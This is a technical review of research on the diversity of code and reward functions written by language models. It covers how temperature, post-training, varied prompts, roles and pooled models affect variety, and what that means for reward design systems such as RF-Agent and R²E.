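In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared code written by models with code written by people. They took 100 easy problems from the contest site Codeforces, with 20 correct human solutions to each, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet write Python until they too had at least 20 correct solutions per problem. A plagiarism detector gave the human solutions a score of zero on every problem and the model solutions very high scores. The models also used a narrower range of algorithms, as labelled by GPT-3.5. Some of this narrowing was an improvement, since the models' programs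 were correct more than twice as often as the human ones and used less time and memory.

A plagiarism score rises when programs share wording, which is only loosely related to sharing an idea. Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, therefore grouped correct solutions by algorithm. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, explained the logic of two programs and decided whether they were alike, and the software built clusters from these verdicts. If $N$ solutions fall into clusters of sizes $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the expected number of different algorithms in a random draw of $K$ of them is

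$$\sum_m \left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-s_m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}\right)$$

Each term is the chance that the draw includes at least one member of that cluster. With 100 solutions in clusters of 90, 9 and 1, a draw of 16 contains 1.97 algorithms on average. Lee and colleagues also computed an effective number of algorithms, which equals the Vendi score when solutions are either identical or unrelated. It is only 1.43 here because it gives little weight to rare clusters.

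For introductory problems from two contest sites, the effective numbers were:

| Who wrote the solutions | AtCoder | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, before instruction tuning | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, instruction-tuned | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| The same model, compressed | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, instruction-tuned and compressed | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.28 | 1.52 |
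| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| People | 2.08 | 2.31 |

Model size had no consistent effect. The larger compressed DeepSeek model produced slightly more varied solutions than the smaller one, but GPT-4o's solutions were less varied than GPT-4o mini's. The GPT figures may be a little low, because Lee and colleagues drew only 20 solutions per problem from those models and 100 from the others, and small samples miss rare algorithms. Variety also did not rise steadily with difficulty. On AtCoder's three levels, GPT-4o's effective number was 1.22, 1.33 and 1.14. On the hardest level, ten attempts included a correct solution only 12% of the time, which left few correct solutions to compare.

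The clusters depend on judging whether two programs use the same idea, and people disagree about this. When two programs differed by 100 to 500 character edits, human raters agreed moderately on whether the model had judged them correctly (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.58). Above 500 edits, kappa fell to 0.25. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether breadth-first and depth-first search are the same idea.

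*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) is the newest measurement and covers models from 2026. It sampled 50 C++ solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems from each of 24 models, mostly open ones, and measured their diversity with a Vendi score. The score used an embedding model trained on the verdicts of larger language models. When every correct solution counted, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most varied model, scoring 4.84 against 14.25 for human solutions to the same problems. In sets of equal size, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came first with 4.32, against 11.29 for people on the problems it could solve. The models also tended to favour whichever of two reference approaches was more popular among people, with a correlation of 0.695. If reward code follows the same pattern, batches should be least varied on standard tasks that have a textbook reward, such as making the Ant run.

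One study found that people used about two algorithms per problem and the other found about 14, largely because the studies counted differently. A yes-or-no judge merges programs that are fairly similar, whereas a Vendi score adds up small differences. If 25 programs all have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, a judge might call them one algorithm, but their Vendi score is 6.6. The counts are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within a single study.

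Comparison with human solutions also sets a high standard, because a pool of human solutions usually has many authors with different habits, while a model's solutions all come from one source. If a model's solutions are less diverse than such a pool, this shows that one model cannot replace many authors, but each batch may still contain more than one idea.

### How much temperature adds

Lee and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.4 on 50 introductory problems, using the 33B DeepSeek model. The number of algorithms among correct solutions rose gradually with temperature, except for a sharp drop at 1.4 on the Codeforces problems, where the model probably wrote too few correct programs to compare. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, a single attempt became less likely to succeed, but a set of ten attempts became more likely to include a success. Above 1.0, both success rates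 fell.

Jangra and Muresan tested three temperatures on three open models. The table gives Vendi scores for sets no larger than the human ones and, in brackets, the share of programs that passed all tests. In the last column, the temperature was 0.8, and the prompt showed the model its earlier solutions and asked for a fundamentally different one.

| Model | $T = 0.2$ | $T = 0.8$ | $T = 1.2$ | Asked for something different |
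|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.42 (76.9%) | 4.14 (76.8%) | 4.58 (76.4%) | 8.83 (74.2%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.46 (44.9%) | 4.23 (44.7%) | 4.71 (43.3%) | 6.18 (44.5%) |
| Phi-4 | 1.85 (33.5%) | 3.22 (31.4%) | 3.73 (27.6%) | 4.16 (24.0%) |

Raising the temperature increased variety in all three models. For the strongest, Gemma 4 31B, going from 0.2 to 1.2 barely reduced correctness, but it closed only about 12% of the gap in variety to human-written sets of the same size, which scored roughly 13. Asking for a different approach closed far more of the gap. For Phi-4, the same temperature change doubled the variety score and raised it more than asking for a different approach did. The Gemma models wrote three to six times as many tokens per answer as Phi-4, probably because they reason before writing code. Each extra token is another random draw that can change the plan, which may be why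 the Gemma models were already fairly varied at 0.2.

Wu and colleagues concluded that changes to sampling were insufficient, but their data agree fairly well with Jangra and Muresan's. For code, Wu and colleagues tried only temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0 and top-p values of 0.9 and 1.0. The higher settings reduced the gap to the human solutions, though it remained large. Jangra and Muresan's data also show some gain and a large remaining gap.

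Wu and colleagues also tried a schedule suited to the problem of early choices, with most of the randomness at the start. The temperature fell steadily from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. They tested it on book reviews, where it did not increase variety. Nobody seems to have tested it on reward code, where the first 50 tokens may be little more than a function's name and inputs.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) used programs that are closer to reward functions because they have no right answer. Each of the 108 prompts describes an input, such as up to 30 sets of four real numbers, and the model decides what to compute from it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as different if their outputs differ on any test input. One of the paper's measures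 is the number of different valid programs divided by the number drawn, 32 per prompt.

By this standard, a temperature can be too low, so that the model repeats the same programs, or too high, so that its code fails. An untuned Llama 3.1 model scored as the most diverse of three on a measure based on embeddings, although very few of its programs ran. A designer who used that measure to choose a temperature would end up with mostly broken code.

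Counting programs as distinct whenever their outputs differ is still a lenient standard for reward functions. The cart's four candidates would count as four programs, although A, B and C are equivalent when episodes never end. Changing one coefficient from 0.5 to 0.6 would also count as producing a different program. If temperature mostly changes coefficients, this measure could therefore show a large increase in variety when comparing policies might show none.

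How much code breaks as temperature rises depends on the model and on top-p. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, to compare always taking the most likely token with sampling at $T = 1$ without a top-p limit. With sampling, the share of correct programs fell from 58.5% to 31.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 89.6% to 84.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. At $T = 1.5$, the Llama model could hardly solve the exercises. A top-p limit can prevent much of the damage, as Wu and colleagues found with book reviews. At $T = 1.5$, 51% of one Llama 2 model's reviews were readable by their criterion without a limit, compared with 99% at $p = 0.9$.

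| Study | What counts as different | Temperatures | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Shared code fragments, summaries and algorithm labels, among correct programs | 0.5 and 1.0 | Some gain, but a large gap to human code remains |
| Lee and colleagues | A language model's verdict on the logic, among correct programs | 0.2 to 1.4 | Gradual gain, with a drop at 1.4 on one site |
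| Shypula and colleagues | Outputs on test inputs, among programs that run | A range | Gain at first, then a loss as code fails |
| Jangra and Muresan | Graded similarity of embeddings, among correct programs | 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2 | A gain of about a third in the strongest model, and a doubling in the weakest |

None of these studies found that temperature has no effect. They disagree mainly about whether the effect is large enough, and those that compared models with people applied a stricter standard. The Shypula measure is the closest to what a reward designer needs, but it requires a further step to remove equivalent reward functions.

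### Where training removes variety

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then post-train it, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns which kind of answer to favour from pairs of answers, often by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass a check or score highly on a scoring model.

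Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage in Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters whose developers published the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 on 15 tasks, three of which involve code, and took the average distance between sentence embeddings. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

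| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, so it imitated a narrow range of answers from the start, which left DPO little variety to remove. Instruct's examples came from more sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its −38 includes some variety that was lost earlier and then regained.

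Earlier evidence pointed to a different training stage. In Wu and colleagues' study of book reviews, the average review was almost entirely positive for 6% of books with the Llama 2 base model, 45% with a version fine-tuned on examples and 82% with a version that had also learned from human preferences, compared with 3% for human reviews. But the two tuned versions came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method. Both results are consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the stage that reduces diversity most depends on the training data.

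Part of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so the tuned model had mostly stopped making varied mistakes. On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, 38% remained. A pass-or-fail test does not reward a model for finding different solutions, and reinforcement learning on code alone kept 90% of the base model's variety on code tasks, while reinforcement learning with general rewards kept all of it.

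The remaining variety matters when a user can sample several times. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of exercises with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct did better, solving 98.2% to Think's 95.7%. The theory of the best of $K$ describes this case, in which the source with the lower average wins once the batch is large enough.

Shypula and colleagues reported the apparently contrary result that tuned models produce more useful variety than base models. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by about 2.5 standard deviations on their pairwise measure of valid, different programs, even though the programs' syntax became more alike. Among valid programs alone, the models tuned on preferences repeated themselves more, but they scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran. For example, if one model writes 20 valid programs out of 32, of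 which 16 are different, and another writes 30, of which 20 are different, the second repeats itself more but still produces more different programs.

That advantage probably matters less for reward code today. Once a strong model has a full description of the interface, nearly all its candidates run, so further tuning cannot add many valid ones, but the repetition among valid candidates would remain. Lee and colleagues' instruction-tuning results are consistent with this. Tuning reduced variety on the easy AtCoder problems, which the model could mostly solve already, and increased it on harder ones.

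Raising the temperature cannot easily undo the narrowing. Suppose that a base model assigns an unusual design a probability of 25% and post-training reduces this to 0.5%. Restoring 25% would take a temperature of about 4.8. At that setting, a correct token that originally had a probability of 99.9% would be replaced by a wrong one 19% of the time, even if there were only one wrong alternative, and no program would work.

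Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested only whether preventing the Think models from reasoning before they answered would help, at a fixed temperature. This lowered accuracy and restored no variety. Jangra and Muresan's results count against the broader conclusion, at least for code. Asking Gemma 4 31B for a different approach more than doubled its score without retraining, to 70.5% of the human score on problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from the model and from humans. Pooling plain answers from all 24 models helped less. Post-training therefore seems to make other designs improbable without removing them. These designs are still hard to reach, because even when Jangra and Muresan named an approach that a model did not normally use, its programs matched that approach only 34.7% of the time,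 up from 15.4%.

### Temperatures in reward-design systems

Reward-design studies show little about how temperature affects their batches of reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* used a temperature of 0.4 throughout. *RHyVE* mixed several temperatures with several prompts, so its results cannot separate their effects. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used Claude Opus 5, which accepts only the default temperature. Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max for both R²E and the systems they compared with it, so a difference in language model cannot explain R²E's lead over Eureka. But R²E also adds roles and a store of its five best rewards, so that lead is not evidence about temperature. No published study appears to have drawn reward functions at several temperatures with everything else fixed and compared the trained policies.

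Reward functions written at a low temperature can still lead to very different results. At temperature 0.4, the probability of the token in the earlier example falls from 25% to 7%, but agents trained with the DoorKey-8×8 rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at that temperature still had widely varying success rates. This is the main reason to doubt that results on contest code apply directly to reward functions. Lee and colleagues' clustering would not separate two programs that differ only in a coefficient, though a coefficient can determine what an agent learns from a reward.

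Designers can also tolerate more broken code than programmers, because a candidate that fails to run wastes only one call to the language model and no training. Suppose that a higher temperature reduces the working candidates in a batch from 16 to 10 without making them worse on average. The best candidate's expected lead over the average then falls from 1.77 to 1.54 standard deviations, and a 15% wider spread in quality makes up for the loss. Errors that let the code run waste more computation, because the designer finds them only after a full training run.

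A designer could begin testing the effect of temperature without training any policies. They could fix the model and the prompt, switch off top-p, draw batches at temperatures of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5, and count the candidates that run. EPIC distances among the candidates that run would then show whether the extra variety goes beyond new names, rescaled totals and shaping. The designer would need to train policies only on the candidates that remained distinct.

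## Experiments with varied prompts, personas and roles

Changing the prompt can make a rare design common without also making broken code more common, which raising the temperature cannot do. It also works on models that no longer accept a temperature setting. Reward-design systems that vary their prompts have reached higher task scores than Eureka, but they also differ from Eureka in several other ways, and their developers did not measure how differently the trained agents behaved.

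### Four ways to change the prompt

Rewording a task can change how likely a model is to write a given reward function, though only swapping synonyms may change nothing. Suppose a model asked for a reward function to make a robot run fast rewards an upright posture in 5% of its candidates, but in 60% if the prompt mentions falls. A batch of 16 candidates from the first prompt has a 56% chance of containing a posture reward, while a batch with eight from each prompt almost certainly contains one.

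Giving the model a persona or role shifts its outputs in a direction that the designer chooses. A model told to act as a cautious safety engineer will probably penalise jerky movement in most of its candidates. The batch then differs from one written without the role, but it may be no more varied, because the role shifts all 16 candidates the same way. To make a batch more varied, the designer has to mix several roles.

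The designer can also ask for several distinct candidates in one reply. The model then writes each candidate with the previous ones in view:

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Suppose that a model produces three designs for a task, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Three separate draws contain 1.28 distinct designs on average, while a list of three without repeats contains all of them. However, two of the designs on that list are ones the model rarely produces, perhaps for good reason. A misreading of the interface in the first entry can also spread to the rest.

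The fourth technique is to show the model earlier candidates and tell it to write something different. The probabilities again depend on what the model has already written, but the designer decides which candidates to show and can add their task scores. Jangra and Muresan more than doubled the variety of one model's answers to contest problems this way. Showing scores complicates the technique in reward design, because a model that sees them can improve by learning what worked, whether or not it writes anything new.

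### Personas and lists outside reward design

The little evidence on personas comes from creative tasks, and no controlled test of personas on reward functions seems to exist. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) considers personas as a set, and distinguishes sets that cover a space evenly from sets that concentrate on its edges. It concludes that the personas that best represent a population need not produce the widest range of ideas. If the same is true of reward code, engineer personas of different ages and nationalities could all produce the same reward for the Ant, and a designer would do better to choose roles by the kind of reward they lead to.

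More information is available on prompts that ask for a list of answers. Verbalized sampling, a technique from 2025, asks a model to write several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then having software draw one joke according to those probabilities. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists verbalized sampling among several prompting methods for variety, as well as one that inserts random strings into the prompt.

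A tuned model may be able to describe more answers than it gives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which deals mainly with simulated survey answers, argues that raising the temperature only resamples a distribution that has already collapsed. If the model can still describe the full range, asking for a description, as this technique does, should recover some of that range.

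*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one reply. The table shows how much of the range of answers to simple questions the first 50 responses covered, with each request in two formats:

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, user prompt | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| All answers with probabilities, user prompt | 89.8% | 84.3% |
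| All answers, system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| All answers with probabilities, system prompt (the original technique) | 79.2% | 68.6% |

Asking for probabilities changed coverage by −6 to +7 percentage points, while changing the format changed it by 11 to 22 points. The probabilities therefore add little to a plain list. They are even less useful to a reward designer, because drawing candidates in proportion to their stated probabilities would mostly return the common design. It makes more sense to train on every candidate in the list.

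Simple questions are also an easy case, because a model can easily detect when it is repeating an answer. Repeats are harder to detect among reward functions, because two functions with different names can behave the same way.

### Several reward functions in one reply

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, built LEARN-Opt, a system that gives a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, a written description of the task and asks for eight distinct reward functions. After training a policy on each, it picks a winner and asks for eight variations on it, repeating this over five iterations in one continuing conversation. To pick the winner, the model writes three evaluation programs and the system selects the candidate that ranks highest on most of them, so the designer does not need to supply a task score.

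Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches for each of five tasks. On Ant, policies trained with the winning reward from each search ran at an average speed of 6.27, with a standard deviation of 2.40, and the fastest reached 8.33. The simulator's hand-written reward gave 7.04. When they trained new policies with the winning rewards and new random seeds, the average winning reward did worse than the hand-written one on all five tasks. They conclude that reward design by language model has high variance and that a designer should run several searches and keep the best result.

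This spread is between the winners of separate searches, so it does not show how varied the eight candidates in a batch were. Much of the spread seems to come from choosing the wrong winner. When Cardenoso and Caarls replaced the model's own evaluation programs with a fixed task score, the average on Ant rose to 8.12 and the standard deviation fell to 0.42. For a quadcopter that has to hover at a target, the average distance from the target fell from 0.64 to 0.35, and the standard deviation fell from 0.54 to 0.07. Both versions used the same request for distinct candidates.

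Cardenoso and Caarls did not test that request on its own. Their comparison with Eureka cannot isolate its effect, because the two systems also received different information about the environment. Eureka received the source code, while LEARN-Opt received a written description. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's near-total failure to open a cabinet to the source code, which did not contain the information the task required.

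Garrabé and colleagues asked GPT-4o for three fitness functions in one reply at a temperature of zero. For grasping a mug, the model proposed functions that measured the height of the mug, how close the gripper was to it, and whether the two were touching. Three separate requests at that temperature would have returned almost the same function each time, so the variety came from asking for a list.

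Garrabé and colleagues used these functions to guide an evolutionary search for robot motions, without reinforcement learning. They tried each function briefly and kept the one that produced the most successes. Their full method found an average of 376 different grasps, compared with 141 when the model wrote a single function and a single behaviour descriptor. But in this task the full method combined 16 descriptors and used only one fitness function after the trial, so most of the extra grasps probably came from the descriptors.

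### A set of coefficients chosen for variety

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* compared a varied set of reward functions proposed by a language model with sets chosen by simpler methods. The task was Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver orders together. Every reward function added the same six components, such as a bonus for picking up a dish, to the game's own score, and each component had a coefficient from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the results of 41 earlier settings and proposed ten new ones in a single reply. The prompt made diverse policies the first priority and good performance the second.

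There were three rival methods. Random selection drew every coefficient independently. Grid selection divided each coefficient's range into ten equal parts and took one value from each part. Surrogate selection trained a small neural network on the same 41 results, had it predict the scores of 1,000 random settings, and kept the best ten. For each method, the experimenters trained agents on the ten settings and combined them into a team that chose its actions by vote. They then paired the team with unfamiliar partners trained on other coefficients. The last three columns give the score in three kitchen layouts:

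| Method | Spread of coefficients | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.06 | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Surrogate | 2.29 | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Grid | 2.95 | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Random | 3.24 | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| The same setting ten times | 0 | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |

Some variety helped, since even random settings beat ten copies of one setting by 27% to 51%. Beyond that, a wider spread did not raise the score. The surrogate's set was the narrowest of the four, but it beat the language model's set on every layout, even though both methods learned from the same 41 results. The grid used no past results and still beat the language model on two of the three layouts.

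In explaining its choices, the model assigned strategies to the settings, such as an emphasis on early steps in the recipe. The study did not check whether the agents followed these strategies or how differently the ten policies played. The fixed template also kept the model from writing new reward components, which a grid cannot do. For choosing coefficients alone, a designer has little reason to prefer a language model to a grid.

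### RF-Agent and the order to write something different

*RF-Agent* contains the most direct test of telling a model to depart from its earlier reward functions. The system stores every candidate in a tree, in which each new candidate hangs from the one it was based on. A search rule picks a promising candidate, called the parent, by weighing its branch's scores against how often the search has already tried that branch. The language model then writes eight new candidates under five different instructions:

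- Two candidates add, remove or reshape reward components in the parent.
- Two change only the parent's coefficients and other settings.
- Two combine the parent with components from high-scoring candidates elsewhere in the tree.
- One follows from the chain of candidates that led to the parent, after the model has worked out which changes helped.
- One must have "a totally different form" from the parent and from a few random candidates on other branches.

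All five prompts include the training results of the candidates they show. In the following test, GPT-4o mini wrote 80 candidates per task, and some versions lacked one or more instructions. Ant is scored by running speed and AllegroHand by how many times in a row the hand turns an object to its target.

| Instructions in use | Ant | AllegroHand |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 6.22 | 22.52 |
| All except "totally different" | 6.08 | 22.19 |
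| Both kinds of edit, and the chain | 5.94 | 21.26 |
| Both kinds of edit, and combination | 5.77 | 21.90 |
| Both kinds of edit | 5.13 | 18.76 |
| Combination and the chain | 4.85 | 19.21 |

Leaving out the instruction to be different lowered the scores by about 2%. These drops, 0.14 and 0.33, are well within the noise, since the full version's standard deviations over five training seeds were 0.90 and 1.83. Adding combination and the chain to the two kinds of edit had a much larger effect, raising the Ant score by 0.95 and the AllegroHand score by 3.43. Both instructions give the model more past results to work with. The instruction to be different applies to only one candidate in eight, so the test does not show what would happen if it applied to half the batch.

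Changing how the model writes had a larger effect. RF-Agent normally has the model state its design idea in a sentence before writing any code. Without that step, scores fell to 5.08 on Ant and 18.07 on AllegroHand.

The published code gives some idea of what the instructions do. For a task in which two hands pass an object, *RF-Agent* prints one parent and a candidate from each instruction. The parent has five components: the object's closeness to its goal, a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty when one hand is further from the object than the other, the hands' closeness to the object, and a small penalty for hands that are far apart. The candidate written from the chain of ancestors has the same five, and at least four of them compute exactly what the parent's do, with the numbers moved into named variables. This candidate is close to a duplicate, and evaluating it would take a full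 training run.

The "totally different" candidate does have a different structure. It keeps the bonus for reaching the goal but replaces the other four components with two new terms. The first is a bonus when a hand is within five centimetres of the object, so the hands get no guidance until they are almost touching it. The second, called `smoothness_reward`, equals $-e^{-0.2v}$, where $v$ is the object's speed. It is −1 when the object is at rest and rises towards 0 as the object speeds up, so it rewards fast movement, which is probably the opposite of what its name suggests. The instruction produced new code in this case, but part of the new code looks like a mistake.

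### R²E: three roles and a shared pool

Chang and colleagues built the whole of R²E, published in October 2026, around roles. The first round is a batch of 16 candidates without roles. From the second round on, the model writes each candidate in one of three roles:

- The Explorer sees the best reward function so far and another good one, which the prompt calls conventional. It has to change at least one important aspect of the behaviour they encourage, preferably by adding, removing or reorganising components.
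- The Guardian sees only the best reward function and makes it steadier, for example by limiting extreme values and rebalancing coefficients, while keeping its logic.
- The Evolver sees the best reward function and another good one, combines useful components from both, and makes one to three small changes.

The good reward functions come from a pool of the five best candidates found in any round. A new candidate enters if it scores higher than the worst of the five, which then drops out. Admission depends on the score alone, so nothing prevents the pool from filling up with near-copies of one design. The number of candidates per role changes from round to round:

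| Round | No role | Explorer | Guardian | Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Besides a persona, each role has its own examples, training results and technical advice. The Explorer and Guardian prompts, for instance, forbid the model from writing out the algebra of quaternions (sets of four numbers that describe rotations) and mark this as the most important rule. One of the original Eureka rewards contained an error in this kind of arithmetic.

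#### Results against other systems

Chang and colleagues compared R²E with Eureka, RF-Agent and an automated version of the evolutionary method REvolve, giving each method the same number of candidates. R²E had the highest average score on all six Isaac tasks and all eight two-handed tasks. The next table gives human-normalised scores for the Isaac tasks, where 1 is the result of the human-written reward. The last column excludes the cabinet task and is calculated from the published scores for the other five.

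| System | Six Isaac tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |

(REvolve's published task scores average 1.97 over the six tasks, not 1.85.) R²E opened the cabinet every time, Eureka 38% of the time, and the human reward 12%. The human reward did so badly on this task that the task dominates the average. On the other five tasks, R²E's lead over Eureka is about a fifth.

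#### What happened when parts were removed

On Ant and ShadowHand, another object-turning task, Chang and colleagues tested removing all three roles, the pool, and each role individually, with the other two roles taking over the missing role's work. Every removal lowered the score. They single out the drop from removing the Guardian on ShadowHand as substantial. Because the Guardian adds the least novelty of the three roles, this result is evidence that variety is not the whole explanation.

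They also tried a fixed schedule, with five Explorers, five Guardians and six Evolvers in every round, and pools of different sizes. The cabinet and Pen columns are success rates:

| Version | Ant | Cabinet | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing schedule, pool of 5 | 7.26 | 1.00 | 23.45 | 0.90 |
| Fixed schedule, pool of 5 | 6.58 | 0.82 | 20.72 | 0.73 |
| Changing schedule, pool of 3 | 6.86 | 0.86 | 23.27 | 0.82 |
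| Changing schedule, pool of 8 | 6.78 | 0.74 | 22.77 | 0.80 |
| Changing schedule, pool of 12 | 5.55 | 0.76 | 21.66 | 0.73 |
| Changing schedule, pool of 16 | 3.84 | 0.52 | 18.16 | 0.56 |

The two schedules use nearly the same mixture of roles. Over four rounds, the changing schedule has 24 Explorers, 20 Guardians and 20 Evolvers, and the fixed one has 20, 20 and 24. The gain must therefore come mostly from the order, with new designs early and refinement late. With the fixed schedule, R²E scored 6.58 on Ant, about the same as Eureka's 6.59, so roles and a pool did not help on that task without the changing schedule.

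A larger pool gives the model more varied examples, but they are worse on average, and scores fell steadily once the pool exceeded about five. The Ant result for a pool of 16 should be treated with caution. The full search with that pool scored 3.84, while a single round of 16 candidates scored 4.83. The full search should do no worse than a single round, because the first round works the same way whatever the pool size and the search never discards its best candidate. The score of 3.84 has a standard deviation of 3.04, which suggests that chance strongly affected it.

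#### What the roles' averages measure

On AllegroHand, the Explorer's candidates averaged 4.9 with the widest spread, the Guardian's averaged 18.8 with very little spread, and the Evolver's averaged 17.7 with a spread in between. Chang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model understands its roles, but a Guardian's scores would be high and close together under almost any instruction to edit, because it starts from the best reward found so far and changes it slightly. Explorers also work earlier, on average between the second and third rounds, while Guardians work in the fourth, when the pool holds better rewards. If the average scores cover the whole search, they partly compare early candidates with late ones.

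The Explorer may still be useful despite its low average score. By the best-of-$K$ formula, the best of eight Explorers is expected to match the Guardian's average if the Explorers' scores have a standard deviation of at least 9.8, twice their average. For the scores to vary that much, most Explorers would have to score near zero and a few very high, which is plausible for a demanding task.

Chang and colleagues did not compare the candidates' code, correlate their rewards or record what the policies did, so the wide spread in the Explorer's scores does not show how many different designs it wrote.

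The printed code for lifting a pot with two hands allows a small check. The first round scored zero, the Explorer found a reward that worked, the Guardian improved it greatly, and the Evolver wrote the final version. The first reward has three components, for hands close to the handles, the pot close to its goal, and low speed. The Explorer's version keeps these three ideas and adds a bonus for upward movement while the pot is low and another for keeping the hands equally close to their handles. The overlap in components is 0.6, so the departure is modest. The Guardian's version has the same five components as the Explorer's, with different numbers and one new limit on a value. Comparing only the components would class these two versions as the same design, although the Guardian's changes led to a large gain.

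The Evolver's version adds a sixth component, `efficiency_bonus`, which is meant to discourage unnecessary hand movement, according to its comment. The code computes it from the distance between the hands and the handles, the same quantity that the first component already rewards, so the component has a new name but doesn't add a new idea.

### Variety, better instructions or memory

The evidence is strongest for memory of past results. In RF-Agent, the instructions that drew on more of the search's history raised the scores far more than the order to be different did. In R²E, optimisation became severely unstable when the model could see only the previous round's best reward. Chang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the size of the batch, which makes it possible to compare searches of similar total size:

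| Search | Candidates | Ant | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 | 0.39 |
| 5 rounds of 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 0.60 |
| 3 rounds of 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 | 0.65 |
| 5 rounds of 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 0.75 |

Five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, though only narrowly on AllegroHand, and used fewer candidates in total (40 rather than 48). If breadth within a round were the main source of improvement, the larger batches should have done better. More rounds give the model more chances to learn from results.

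Better instructions also explain part of the gains. RF-Agent did worse without the sentence about the design idea, and LEARN-Opt seems to have benefited from a fuller description of the cabinet task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a fixed list of common mistakes raised success rates considerably. None of these changes involved asking the model for variety, and a clearer prompt may even reduce variety by ruling out the designs that fail.

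The evidence that variety itself helps comes mainly from two results in R²E. The method performed better when it explored early, with nearly the same overall mixture of roles, and worse without the Explorer. Both results fit the idea that a search must find a good design before it can refine one, and that a model editing only its best candidate may never find one. This would also explain why the instruction to be different added so little to RF-Agent, which already keeps many branches in its search and has a separate instruction for changing components.

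Removing all the roles from R²E while keeping the pool comes closest to a test of varied prompts alone, and it clearly lowered the scores on both tasks. But the roles' prompts also contain the rule about rotations and the advice on balancing components, which were presumably removed too unless Chang and colleagues moved them into the common prompt.

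## Experiments with several source models

When a designer changes only the role or the wording of the prompt, the same language model still writes every candidate, so they all share its tendencies. The designer can avoid this by pooling, in which several source models each write part of one batch. Pooling has widened an evolutionary search for game-playing programs. In reward design, researchers have compared source models and used them in turn, but they do not seem to have pooled them.

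### What pooling could gain and lose

Companies train their models on different data and tune them differently, so one model may tend to write reward functions that reward a running robot for speed alone, while another's also penalise jerky movement. Reward functions from the same model share a bias towards higher or lower quality. A batch from several models contains several such biases, and at least one may be towards higher quality.

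If the source model's offset accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores, the best of 16 candidates from one model has an expected lead of 0.88 standard deviations (σ). Splitting the batch between two equally good models with unrelated offsets raises the lead to about 1.2σ, as would splitting it between two such prompts. The variances that Haase and colleagues found for uses of a plastic bottle imply a lead of 1.41σ for 16 models answering one prompt, compared with 1.36σ for one model answering 16 prompts.

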